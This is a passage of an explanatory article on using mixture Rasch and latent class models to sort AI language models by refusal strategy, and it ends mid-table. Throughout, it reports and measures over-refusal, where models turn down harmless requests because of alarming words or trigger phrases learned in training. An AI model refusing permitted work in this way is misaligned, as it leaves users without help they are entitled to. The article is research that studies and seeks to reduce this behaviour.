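# Mixture Rasch and latent class models for finding different refusal strategies in AI models

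## Refusals as test data: the Rasch model and latent class analysis

Mixture Rasch models and latent class models are statistical methods for finding unlabelled groups among test-takers. Researchers in psychology and education developed them for exams and questionnaires. The same methods apply to AI language models, with each language model as a test-taker, each prompt as a question, and refusal or non-refusal as the recorded response. The groups then represent refusal strategies, meaning different reasons why language models decline requests. These methods can test the hypothesis that today's language models divide in this way.

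### Two equal scores

Suppose that two language models, A and B, receive the same six prompts. Each refuses three of them, but not the same three. With 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, the record looks like this:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Prompt 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Such a table is a response matrix. Each row belongs to one respondent and each column to one item, here a prompt. Real matrices tend to have far more columns than rows. For example, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix of 81 language models and 398 prompts.

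The same language model should count as two respondents, with a row for each, when two set-ups make it behave very differently. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, gave 250 harmless prompts to Meta's Llama 2 with and without its original system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the prompts with the system prompt and 14% without it. With the system prompt, it also partially refused another 21.6%, for instance by declining first and then helping anyway. Whoever fills in the matrix has to decide whether to score these as 0 or 1, and the scores alone don't show that judgement. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave a 1 to whichever response the benchmark rewards, which generally means a refusal on a harmful prompt and an answer on a harmless one. A study of refusal itself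 needs 1 to mean refusal in every column.

Now suppose prompts 1 to 3 are harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" from someone who wants to stop a stuck program. Refusing one of these is an over-refusal, which *OR-Bench* (2024) defines as declining to help although a safe and plausible answer is possible. Another of its examples is a shopkeeper who wants to know which shoplifting methods to look out for. Prompts 4 to 6 are mildly worded requests that would do some harm. For example, "Please write ten happy reviews of a restaurant that opens next month" is a request for reviews that would mislead people.

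Respondent A's row fits wording-based refusal, in which a model refuses prompts that contain alarming words, whatever they request. Röttger and colleagues suspected something like this in the language models of 2023 and called it lexical overfitting. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) found that adding a single unrelated harm word still made eight current language models refuse more often. Respondent B's row fits harm-based refusal, in which a model refuses requests that would do harm, however the user words them.

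A and B each refused three requests, so a ranking by number of refusals puts them level, even though A turned away three harmless users and helped with three harmful requests, while B made neither mistake. Stewart and colleagues point out that two language models with the same total safety score can differ sharply on a specific behaviour. Testing researchers know the same problem from tests of people. In *Fitting the Mixed Rasch Model to a Reading Comprehension Test*, Baghaei and Carstensen (2013) argue that if readers with equal scores used different strategies to reach their answers, one common scale no longer compares them fairly.

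Still, two rows of six prompts are weak evidence that A and B use different strategies. Respondents are erratic, so A and B might share one strategy and differ by chance. To tell chance from strategy, an analyst needs many rows and an exact statement of what the rows should look like if respondents differ only in their general readiness to refuse.

### The Rasch model

The Danish researcher Georg Rasch supplied such a statement for tests. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, gave each person one number and each test item one number, and let the product of the two fix the odds of a correct answer. After taking logarithms the product becomes a difference, and for refusals the formula reads:

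P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the respondent's strictness, its general readiness to refuse, and δ is the prompt's refusal threshold, known in testing as item difficulty. When θ equals δ, the respondent refuses half the time. Only strict respondents usually refuse a prompt with a high threshold.

For a prompt with δ = 1.5, a respondent with θ = 0.5 is one unit below the threshold, so it refuses with probability 1 / (1 + e¹), or about 0.27. A stricter respondent with θ = 2.5 is one unit above the threshold and refuses with probability about 0.73. These units are logits, which measure log-odds, so each additional logit of strictness multiplies the odds of refusal by e, about 2.72, on every prompt.

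The formula makes the strong assumptions that each prompt has the same threshold for all respondents and that the curve from "rarely refuses" to "nearly always refuses" is equally steep for all prompts. The model also assumes that, for a respondent of given strictness, refusing one prompt does not change the probability of refusing another. Two columns of refusals will still correlate across the whole population, because strict respondents tend to refuse both prompts. Rasch made the same point about test items, which can correlate strongly across a population because its members differ in ability.

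### Why the total is enough

The formula implies that if the Rasch model holds, the number of refusals in a respondent's row is a sufficient statistic for θ. Once we know that number, learning which prompts the respondent refused tells us nothing more about θ.

Two prompts are enough to see why. Let their thresholds be δ₁ = −1 and δ₂ = 1, and consider a respondent that refuses exactly one of them. The probability of refusing only the first is proportional to exp(θ − δ₁), and the probability of refusing only the second is proportional to exp(θ − δ₂), with the same denominator in both cases. Dividing one by the other gives

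exp(θ − δ₁) / exp(θ − δ₂) = exp(δ₂ − δ₁) = e² ≈ 7.4.

Strictness has cancelled. Among respondents with one refusal, about 88% will have refused the low-threshold prompt, and this share is the same for very lenient respondents as for very strict ones. Hence the identity of the refused prompt is evidence about the thresholds and none at all about θ. With more prompts the algebra is the same. The probability of a whole row x, given strictness θ and thresholds δᵢ, is

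P(x) = exp(θr − Σ xᵢδᵢ) / Π (1 + exp(θ − δᵢ)),

where r is the number of refusals. Strictness meets the answers only in the product θr, so once r is known the rest of the row has nothing to add. Rasch used this to estimate the item numbers without knowing the person numbers, and the other way round.

Analysts have a practical reason to want the total score to be sufficient. In *Ordering Individuals with Sum Scores*, Zwitser and Maris (2025) argue that accountability requires an examiner who judges people by a sum to reach the same conclusions as the complete pattern of answers would support. A sufficient total guarantees this.

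But the guarantee holds only when the responses fit the model. A teaching exercise from Andrich, in *Sufficiency* (2019), lists three people who each got 21 of 42 questions right and so receive the same estimate, −0.004 logits. One of them solved nearly all the easier questions and few of the harder ones, while another's correct answers are scattered across the whole range of difficulty. The second pattern should make an analyst doubt that the estimate means much for that person, but the problem can't be seen from the estimate alone, and the same is true for A and B.

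Refusal data give reason to doubt the Rasch assumption that all prompts separate strict from lenient respondents equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model, which extends the Rasch model by letting this sharpness differ between prompts. Sharpness varied about tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected the assumption of equal sharpness on all eight. Under the two-parameter model, a plain count of refusals is no longer sufficient, because sharper prompts have to be given more weight.

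### What kind of scale strictness is

The other attraction of the Rasch model is that it is said to measure on an interval scale. On such a scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured, but the zero point is set by convention. Stevens (1946) used Centigrade and Fahrenheit as examples in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (text reproduced by Open Measure). On either scale, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, although the two scales put zero at different temperatures.

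Raw counts usually fail this test. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, requires that a gain from 15 to 20 points represent the same improvement as a gain from 25 to 30, and notes that a count of correct answers does not meet this requirement when the questions differ in difficulty. Counts of refusals also bunch up near the ends of the range. If 100 prompts all have threshold 0, a respondent whose strictness rises from 0 to 1 goes from an expected 50 refusals to 73. A rise in strictness from 3 to 4, the same distance in logits, increases the expected count only from about 95 to 98. A respondent that refuses everything, or nothing, has no finite estimate of θ, because a larger (or smaller) value would always fit its row better.

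The zero of the logit scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every strictness and every threshold leaves all the differences θ − δ unchanged, so analysts commonly fix the zero by making the thresholds sum to zero. Researchers disagree about whether equal intervals in logits also represent equal amounts of the underlying quantity. *The Length of a Logit*, a note on Rasch measurement, grants that all logits have the same length in log-odds but adds that they need not represent the same amount of the underlying quantity from one experiment to the next. Conjoint measurement theory sets out which orderings in the data would justify a claim to equal units. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) argues that the Rasch model can in principle satisfy that theory, but concedes that fitting the model does not achieve this automatically. For refusals, it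 seems safer to claim only that a gap of one logit means the same proportional change in the odds everywhere on the scale, provided the model fits.

### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis starts from the opposite picture. It has no scale of strictness and instead sorts respondents into latent classes, groups that nobody observes directly and that the analyst infers from the answers. Gollini and Murphy (2013), in *Mixture of Latent Trait Analyzers for Model-Based Clustering of Categorical Data*, define it through two sets of numbers. Each class g has a size π_g, the probability that a randomly chosen respondent belongs to it. Each class also has its own probability p_ig of a 1 on each item i, here a refusal. Within a class the answers are independent, so the probability of a row is

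P(x) = Σ_g π_g Π_i p_ig^(xᵢ) (1 − p_ig)^(1 − xᵢ).

The order of the prompts by refusal rate can differ between classes. For example, one class may refuse prompt 1 often and prompt 4 rarely, while another may do the reverse.

A wording-based class might refuse each of the first three of the six prompts with probability 0.8 and each of the last three with probability 0.2, and a harm-based class might do the reverse. Respondent A's row then has probability 0.8⁶, about 0.26, in the wording-based class and 0.2⁶, about 0.00006, in the harm-based class, a ratio of 4,096 to 1. If the two classes are equally large, A almost certainly belongs to the wording-based class. In a real analysis, the analyst chooses the number of classes, and the fitting procedure estimates their sizes and refusal probabilities from the matrix.

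A limitation of latent class analysis is that it assumes all members of a class have the same probability of refusing a given prompt. Under this assumption, if one member refuses four prompts and another refuses two, the difference is due to chance rather than to one member being stricter.

### The gap each model leaves

In the Rasch model, respondents can differ only in how strict they are. If ten respondents have A's row and ten have B's, every prompt has ten refusals, so the fit gives all six prompts the same threshold. Every respondent has three refusals, so all twenty receive the same strictness. With equal thresholds, each of the twenty ways to refuse three prompts out of six is equally likely. The chance that a respondent with three refusals has A's row or B's row is therefore 1 in 10, and the chance that all twenty do is 1 in 10²⁰. Changing the thresholds doesn't improve the fit,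 since lowering those of prompts 1 to 3 makes A's row more likely but B's row less likely. Yet the output would be twenty identical, ordinary-looking scores. *Why Fuss about Statistical Sufficiency?*, another note on Rasch measurement, explains that when items work differently for different respondents, the total over everyone is no longer sufficient, but it may be possible to split the data into subsets that each have their own sufficient total.

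Latent class analysis can find such subsets, but it handles differences of degree poorly. Suppose all respondents follow the same strategy, but half are lenient and half are strict. On each of two prompts, the lenient ones refuse with probability 0.1 and the strict ones with probability 0.9. Overall, respondents refuse each prompt half the time, so a single class with independent answers predicts that 25% refuse both, when 41% actually do. A second class fixes the misfit, but the two classes differ only in how often they refuse. If strictness varies smoothly, even two classes are not enough. Gollini and Murphy warn more generally that when answers within the real groups are not independent, latent class analysis will suggest more groups than exist.

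In *Rasch Models in Latent Classes* (1990), Rost analyzed a ten-question physics test taken by 869 adults and found that the latent classes separated people by overall level before they separated them by the type of question they did well on. With up to three classes, the classes simply ranked people from weak to strong, which did not explain why the Rasch model fitted the test so badly. When Rost allowed a fourth class, the middle group split into people who did better on five more theoretical questions, such as why a perpetual motion machine would not work, and people who did better on five practical ones, such as drawing a circuit for two lamps. The weakest and strongest classes did not split.

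The same thing would be a problem with refusals. In a matrix the size of Stewart and colleagues', each additional class adds 398 probabilities and one class size to estimate from only 81 rows. An analyst who needs three classes for wording-based refusal (lenient, middling and strict) and three more for harm-based refusal would have to estimate about 2,400 numbers, with about 13 respondents per class. Rost's solution was to give each class its own Rasch model, so that respondents in the same class can differ in level.

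## What makes a language model refuse: alarming words and assessed harm

Fitting a separate Rasch model in each class is worthwhile only if there is reason to expect classes. For language models, the proposed reason is the split between refusals based on wording and refusals based on harm. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by adding words to prompts, changing the examples a model learns from, and reading activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text.

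### Adding one unrelated word

Zhang and colleagues found that adding a single word to prompts made all eight of their models refuse more often. They designed the test so that the word had no role in the request. They chose 321 prompts that were labeled harmful in the source dataset and that Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, refused at most 80% of the time, so that the refusal rate could still rise. They inserted one of 99 harm words, such as "bomb", at the start, middle or end of each prompt and changed nothing else. The model answered every version ten times, and a second language model marked the answers that contained an explicit refusal.

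To test whether a stray word simply confuses the model about what the user wants, Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-4B, in a separate chat, to name the word that had slipped in by accident. On the prompts where it could almost always do so, refusal still rose by 31 percentage points with the word at the start, 19 in the middle and 33 at the end.

To compare models, they used the 130 prompts that all eight had answered at least some of the time, with identical texts for each. A harm word at the end had these effects:

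| Model | Refusal without the word | Rise, in percentage points | Rise, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10% | 10 | 0.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4% | 11 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 4% | 18 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3% | 29 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22% | 37 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22% | 38 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17% | 46 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22% | 49 | 2.2 |

The last column converts the averages into logits, which is only a rough guide because each average pools many different prompts. The conversion changes the order of the models. Llama-3.2-3B moves from fifth place to first because its refusal rate started very low. The models don't form two clear groups in either column, one that reacts to words and one that does not, but eight models, five from one family, are too few to rule such groups out.

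These 130 prompts are labeled harmful, so the extra refusals are not over-refusals. The clearest figure for harmless prompts alone comes from Qwen3.5-4B, where Zhang and colleagues appended ten especially potent words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, to 20 ordinary requests that the model refused less than 1% of the time. Refusal was 37 points higher than with neutral words in the same place. In a further test on all eight models, the researchers used measurements inside the model to predict the effect of each added word. Refusal rose with the predicted effect across a set of prompts that was half harmless and half harmful. In harmless prompts that the models over-refused, replacing one alarming word with a milder synonym lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2. A synonym can shift the meaning, though, and a language model judged only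 61% of the rewrites to be the same request. For those rewrites, refusal fell by 2 to 16 points.

Harm assessment could also explain these results, so they don't prove that the models refuse because of wording. When Qwen3.5-4B refused ordinary requests with an added word, it treated the word as part of what the user wanted in 98.6% of its refusals. A model that only assessed harm might react the same way to a recipe request that ends in a sexual slur, because it would have to guess why the slur is there. The two largest Qwen models also reacted most strongly and the smallest one least, which fits poorly with the idea of a crude reflex that better comprehension removes.

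### Do models react to the same words?

If wording-based refusal is a single strategy, the models that use it should react to roughly the same words. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ranked the vocabulary of each model. They paired 24 harm words with neutral words of similar length, such as "bomb" with "garden", and appended both versions to 96 prompts. They then took the activations just before the model starts its reply and subtracted those for the neutral version from those for the harm version. The average of these differences is a direction in the space of activations. Adding a multiple of it to the activations raised refusal by 4 to 39 points, depending on the model, without any change to the prompt. The researchers then appended 71,583 words to a fixed set of prompts and measured how far each word moved the activations along this direction.

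The other seven models' word rankings correlate with Qwen3.5-4B's at between 0.36 (Phi-4-mini) and 0.76 (Qwen3.5-9B), where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Correlations among those seven range from 0.29 to 0.81, and the Qwen models' rankings are the most similar to one another. Sixty words are in the top 1% of all eight rankings, whereas eight unrelated rankings would probably share none.

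The correlation of 0.36 is limited evidence that models differ, because two rankings for the same model can differ as much. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the words for Qwen3.5-4B again, using ordinary harmless prompts instead of over-refused ones, the two rankings correlated at only 0.32. Some of the disagreement between models is also probably noise, since the rankings for the other seven models used only eight prompts each, against 48 for Qwen3.5-4B.

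The reaction to a word therefore depends on the text around it. In Röttger and colleagues' XSTest, "kill" is the top word in both the harmless prompts and the harmful ones that accompany them. Yet a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher on the direction than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 94% of the time. The direction responds to alarming words, but it also partly reflects what the user is asking.

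### How training attaches refusal to wording

Safety training commonly shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals until it learns to refuse such requests. The pairs don't mark which part of a request calls for the refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. The deception makes the request harmful, but the text also contains "create a video" and "Can you help me". The model can learn to associate refusal with these harmless phrases too, and the paper calls such phrases refusal triggers.

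To test this, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the harm from each training request and keep everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one and retrieve documents legally. GPT-4o then reworded each harmless version three times, moving further from the training text each time. The last rewording of the filing cabinet request asked only how to "safely obtain documents from an office environment". The table gives the refusal rates for a version of Meta's Llama 3 that refused very little beforehand.

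| Harmless prompt | Before safety training | After training on refusals only | After training with 20% weight on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, rest kept | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| First rewording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Second rewording | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Third rewording | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

A model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything, so its refusals are weak evidence of what triggers them. The right-hand column is more informative because the other 80% of the training weight went to harmless requests with normal answers. Refusal still reached 71% on the prompts closest to the training text, then fell to 45% as the wording moved away from it. For Llama 2, trained by a slightly different method with the same weighting, refusal fell from 67% to 32%.

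Even the 45% may include some general strictness. In a related experiment, Xue and colleagues trained the same version of Llama 3 on refusals together with about 22,000 general-purpose examples, after which it refused 96% of the school maths problems in a standard test set. When they replaced the general-purpose examples with 248 harmless requests built from the triggers, it refused 1%. Two respondents that start as the same model can therefore refuse at very different rates because their developers chose different harmless training data.

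Some triggers, such as "Create a video", also don't fit the usual contrast between words and harm. The phrase isn't alarming, and a model that refuses it is reacting to the prompt's resemblance to its training examples rather than to alarming words or harm. Such a model would over-refuse some bland prompts, and which ones would depend on its training set.

The form of the refusals in the training data has an effect of its own. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each training refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They trained four models that had no earlier instruction training on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only how the safety examples answered. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model did not properly answer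 came out as follows:

| Form of the answers in the safety examples | Harmless prompts not properly answered |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 61% |
| Fixed neutral opening, then explanation | 56% |
| Stock refusal only | 52% |
| Refusal in varied wording, then explanation | 45% |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 40% |
| Explanation only | 29% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 20% |

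In every row the model complied with at most 6% of the requests in two sets of harmful prompts, so safety varied much less than over-refusal. The fixed neutral opening, "Thank you for asking!", led to almost as much over-refusal as a stock refusal. Kim and Kim take this as a sign that regular templates encourage a model to rely on surface cues. They also examined which part of the prompt most influenced the start of the reply, using 79 harmless prompts. After training with stock refusals and explanations, that part was a risky word in 61% of cases and a meaningful part of the request in only 9%. After training on explanations alone, it was a meaningful part of the request in 78 of the 79.

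In another experiment, Kim and Kim tried to make a model sensitive to one chosen word. They put the stock refusal in front of answers only when the training request contained that word, for example "shoot", and gave explanations alone for the rest. The resulting model complied with 72% of 50 harmless prompts that contained "shoot", against 88% for a model trained without stock refusals. The same procedure lowered compliance by 10 points for "drug", 6 for "kill" and 12 for "steal". Compliance fell by 24 points for "money", but it also fell by 18 points on the same prompts in the four models whose stock refusals accompanied other words, so only about 6 points, or three of the 50 prompts, can be attributed to the word itself. The results for "shoot" and "steal" better support the claim that training can tie refusal to a single word.

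### Refusing without assessing harm

None of these experiments shows whether a model that over-refuses has mistaken the request for a harmful one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using the activations of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the fixed formatting that follows it, just before the reply. At each point, they computed one average for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for harmless requests that the model refused.

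The over-refused prompts resembled the harmless ones at the end of the request but the refused ones just before the reply. This suggests that the models represent these requests as harmless, or at least compute something that distinguishes them from harmful requests, but still refuse them.

Zhao and colleagues backed this up with an intervention. They defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. They defined a refusal direction as the difference between average activations for refused and answered requests, measured before the reply. The two directions are only weakly aligned (their cosine similarity is about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 would mean the same direction). They then appended a question to harmless requests, asking the model to reply "Certainly" or "No" to whether the prompt could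 cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction turned "No" into "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left "No" in place, which suggests that a model can be pushed towards refusing a request without coming to assess it as harmful.

This supports the possibility that models can refuse for reasons other than assessed harm, as wording-based refusal requires. It does not show that alarming words cause such refusals. It also does not sort the three models into kinds, because all three contain both directions. The models may differ in how strongly the harm assessment leads to refusal. The harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, but in Llama 2 and Qwen2 it produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did.

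Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated the comparison with 15 open models from four developers and also found the separation. Every pair of models gave different verdicts on between 115 and 317 prompts, and they used these disagreements to test what scores computed from the activations reflect. If a score reflects only the request, it cannot show which of the two models refused. This was largely true of the score taken at the end of the request, which was similar across models. The score taken just before the reply followed each model's own decision. The models seem to differ more in how they respond to a request than in what they register about it.

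Mishra and colleagues also question how much the harm score reflects an assessment of harm. In all 15 models, a simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs ranked reworded prompts by harm better than Zhao and colleagues' score did. More elaborate readings of the same activations only matched a classifier based on a numerical summary of the sentence. The apparent assessment of harm inside the model may therefore be largely a good summary of the text. The difference between reacting to wording and reacting to harm would then be a matter of degree, ranging from reacting to single words to reacting to the meaning of the whole request.

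### Changing harm and wording separately

A direct test of the two strategies would change the harm of a request while keeping its wording equally alarming, and change the wording while keeping the harm the same. Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) came close to the second part of this test in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*. They gave six models 75 requests for films or series, each with a note that the user is a teenager, and then replaced one adjective with "explicit" or "naughty", so that "Recommend a good movie" became "Recommend an explicit movie". Another language model judged whether each reply suited a teenager, as replies to both versions should.

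The alarming word reduced unsuitable replies in five of the six models, by 15 to 57 percentage points, mainly because the models refused more often. The change was not statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5. The same models often recommended adult films when the request contained no such word. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsuitable replies to 80% of the plain requests for films and series, but to none of 43 requests that openly concerned drugs, alcohol or sex. The models' caution seems to depend on a verbal cue, but a model that assesses harm well should also become more careful when the word is added, because a teenager who asks for an explicit film is asking for something different. Misra and colleagues grant that the added word may change the meaning of the request.

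The alarming word had the opposite effect on Gemini 3 Flash. It raised the model's rate of unsuitable replies by 57 to 60 points, perhaps because the model took the adjective as an instruction about what to recommend. A difference in strictness cannot explain this, because a stricter or more lenient model would still move in the same direction as the others.

Other researchers have written prompts that keep the wording roughly constant and change the harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs a request to explain a political event with a request to argue for one side of it. Its other prompts put alarming words in harmless settings, such as "shoot" in competitive games or "morphine" in academic chemistry. Training on the pairs sharply reduced over-refusal of similar prompts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) makes small edits that turn sensitive requests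 into benign ones but keep the topic, key terms and structure. A crossed prompt set would vary both wording and harm, so that the effect of each can be estimated with the other held fixed.

### Other reasons to refuse

A latent class in refusal data need not correspond to either of the two strategies. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* separates refusals on safety grounds from refusals due to a lack of knowledge. Analysts can easily confuse these two kinds of refusal, since many studies detect refusals by searching for stock phrases. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I'm unable", which could introduce either kind, and human reviewers then check the results. If some respondents say they don't know more readily than others, they could form a class unrelated to safety.

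The user's identity can matter as well. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that over-refusal rates on tasks such as judging whether a text is polite vary with the persona, a social identity written into the prompt. Respondents that react to personas would differ from the rest only if the prompt set contains personas.

Several kinds of training or set-up might also create distinct strategies. For example, *Think Before Refusal* prompts a model to reflect on safety before it decides whether to refuse, with the aim of reducing over-refusals. If the reasoning follows a written policy, thresholds should be low for requests the policy forbids and high for those it allows, and they would shift when the developer rewrites the policy. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) applies a similar idea to a safety classifier. Its instructions list four groups of harm, from privacy to malicious uses,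 and the classifier states the user's intent in one sentence before it labels the request "harmful" or "safe".

Such a classifier can run as a separate filter before a language model. Zhao and colleagues describe guard models that screen a request, and the system may then block it before it reaches the language model. In that case, the respondent is the whole system, and its row contains refusals by both the filter and the model. Two unrelated models could end up in the same class only because they share a filter.

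Another approach does not limit the model to either refusing or complying. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues on "safe-completions", which they describe as output-centric safety training because it focuses on the safety of the reply and not just the type of request. A model trained this way might answer the harmless part of a request and leave out the rest. If the analyst scores partial answers as 0, the model appears lenient, even where it withholds the same dangerous details as a model that refuses outright.

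### Two kinds of model, or one kind with two cues

The evidence on words and harm allows two readings, and a small formula makes the difference precise. Let W be 1 if a prompt contains alarming words and H be 1 if it asks for something harmful, with 0 otherwise. Suppose that the log-odds of refusal are

θ + aW + bH,

where a and b are the respondent's weights for wording and harm, and a harmless, mildly worded prompt has a threshold of zero. Consider three respondents with the same strictness, θ = −4, but different weights:

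| Type of prompt | a = 5, b = 3 | a = 4, b = 4 | a = 3, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, mild wording | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Harmful, mild wording | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Harmful, alarming wording | 98% | 98% | 98% |

With equal numbers of each type of prompt, all three respondents have the same expected number of refusals, but the first refuses mostly because of wording and the third mostly because of harm. If real respondents resemble only the first and the third, there are two kinds of model, but if just as many resemble the second, the two strategies are the ends of a continuous range.

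Most of the experiments on the models' workings favour the view that language models all refuse in the same basic way but give different weights to alarming words and assessed harm. All eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested reacted to an added word, but the sizes of their reactions do not fall into two groups. Zhao and colleagues found separate internal signs of assessed harm and of refusal in each model they examined, and Mishra and colleagues found that 15 models largely shared the harm score. Kim and Kim reduced one model's over-refusal rate from 61% to 20% by changing the form of its training answers, and the rate fell in fairly even steps, without a jump from one strategy to another.

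The case for two kinds of model is that the weights depend on developers' training recipes, which are not spread evenly across the possibilities. Developers differ in whether they use stock refusals or explanations and whether they place a filter in front of the model, and models from the same developer often share data. The closer agreement among the Qwen word rankings fits this account. The reversed reaction of Gemini 3 Flash also fits, in a different way, because it is hard to place on a range from mild to strong sensitivity. The evidence for a continuum is also limited, because much of it comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and commercial systems with filters and long reasoning may be more sharply divided.

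Respondents can therefore form distinct groups even if the underlying mechanism is continuous. If a few training recipes dominate, the weights respondents place on alarming words and assessed harm will cluster around the values those recipes produce. A mixture Rasch model could find these clusters even though every respondent uses both cues.

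## How the mixture Rasch model works, and why two classes break one scale

Rost proposed the mixture Rasch model for tests that people can solve in more than one way.

### Rost's equations

In class g, a respondent with strictness θ refuses prompt i with probability

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ_ig))).

This is the ordinary Rasch formula, except that the threshold δ now depends on the class as well as the prompt. The same prompt may have a threshold of −1 in one class and +1 in another. All the thresholds of one class together form its threshold profile. Rost fixes the arbitrary zero of the scale by requiring the thresholds to sum to zero within each class. (His own formulas use item easiness, which is the threshold with the opposite sign.)

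As in latent class analysis, the probability of a row of answers x is an average over the classes, weighted by their sizes π_g:

P(x) = Σ_g π_g P(r | g) P(x | r, g).

Here r is the number of refusals in the row. P(r | g) is the share of class g with that total, which depends on how strict the members are. P(x | r, g) is the probability that a member of class g with r refusals refuses these particular prompts. It equals exp(−Σ xᵢδ_ig) divided by the sum of the same expression over all rows with r refusals. Strictness cancels out of this probability, as it did in the ordinary Rasch model. Rost estimates the shares P(r | g) directly, so he doesn't have to assume that strictness follows a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

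The model therefore cannot classify a respondent that refuses everything or nothing. Only one response pattern has no refusals and only one has all refusals, so in both cases P(x | r, g) equals 1 in every class and the thresholds cannot distinguish the classes.

With a single class, the formula reduces to the Rasch model. If there are several classes and all members of a class have the same strictness, each prompt has one fixed refusal probability per class, and the model is ordinary latent class analysis. For example, if every member has a strictness of 0, thresholds of −1.39 and +1.39 give refusal probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, as in the earlier wording-based class.

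Letting strictness vary within a class means fewer classes are needed, but the model still has many parameters. With k prompts and h classes, Rost counts h − 1 class sizes, h(k − 1) thresholds and 2 + h(k − 2) shares of totals. For two classes and the 398 prompts of Stewart and colleagues, that makes 1,589 parameters, against about 2,400 for six ordinary latent classes. Rost notes that assuming a shape for the distribution within classes would remove nearly half of them, but the remaining 800 or so would still be a lot to estimate from 81 rows.

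### The physics test again

The ordinary Rasch model fitted Rost's ten-question physics test badly. When he split the 869 adults into high and low scorers, the two halves gave significantly different item difficulties (chi-square 63 on 9 degrees of freedom, against about 9 expected by chance). Six of the ten questions fitted poorly, so dropping one or two would not have fixed the fit.

The mixture Rasch model separated theoretical from practical knowledge with two classes, whereas latent class analysis had needed four. One class, with 46% of the adults, did relatively well on the theoretical questions, and the other, with 36%, did relatively well on the practical ones. Rost could not assign the remaining 18% to a class because they had solved either none of the questions (150 people) or all of them (8 people).

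He then compared the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit but penalizes each estimated number. The four-class latent class model had a better AIC than the two-class mixture Rasch model, even though it estimates 43 numbers and the mixture model only 37. Rost concluded that the test does not really satisfy the Rasch model, even when the model allows for two kinds of people. But the mixture model was much better than both the one-class Rasch model and the two-class latent class model. The example is therefore better evidence for two groups than for a Rasch scale inside each group. Refusal data may well give the same result, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that prompts differ in sharpness.

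A class found in this way may not reflect a strategy. *An Application of the Mixed Rasch Model* (Rost, 2008) reproduces a summary of Kaiser and Keller's work on ecological behavior, in which the groups differ because their circumstances make some behaviors easier and others harder. Language models that share a filter could form a class for a similar reason.

### Four prompts and two classes

A small example shows what happens when an analyst puts two classes on one scale. It uses one prompt of each kind from a crossed prompt set:

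- harmful, in alarming words: "How do I poison my neighbor's dog?"
- harmless, in alarming words: "How do I kill a Python process?"
- harmful, in plain words: "Please write ten happy reviews of a restaurant that opens next month"
- harmless, in plain words: "How do I boil an egg?"

The next table gives invented thresholds for a wording-based class and a harm-based class, and the refusal rates of respondents with strictness 0. The last column pools equal numbers of respondents from each class.

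| Prompt | Threshold, wording-based | Threshold, harm-based | Refusal rate, wording-based | Refusal rate, harm-based | Refusal rate, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | −2 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Harmless, alarming words | −1 | +1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Harmful, plain words | +1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
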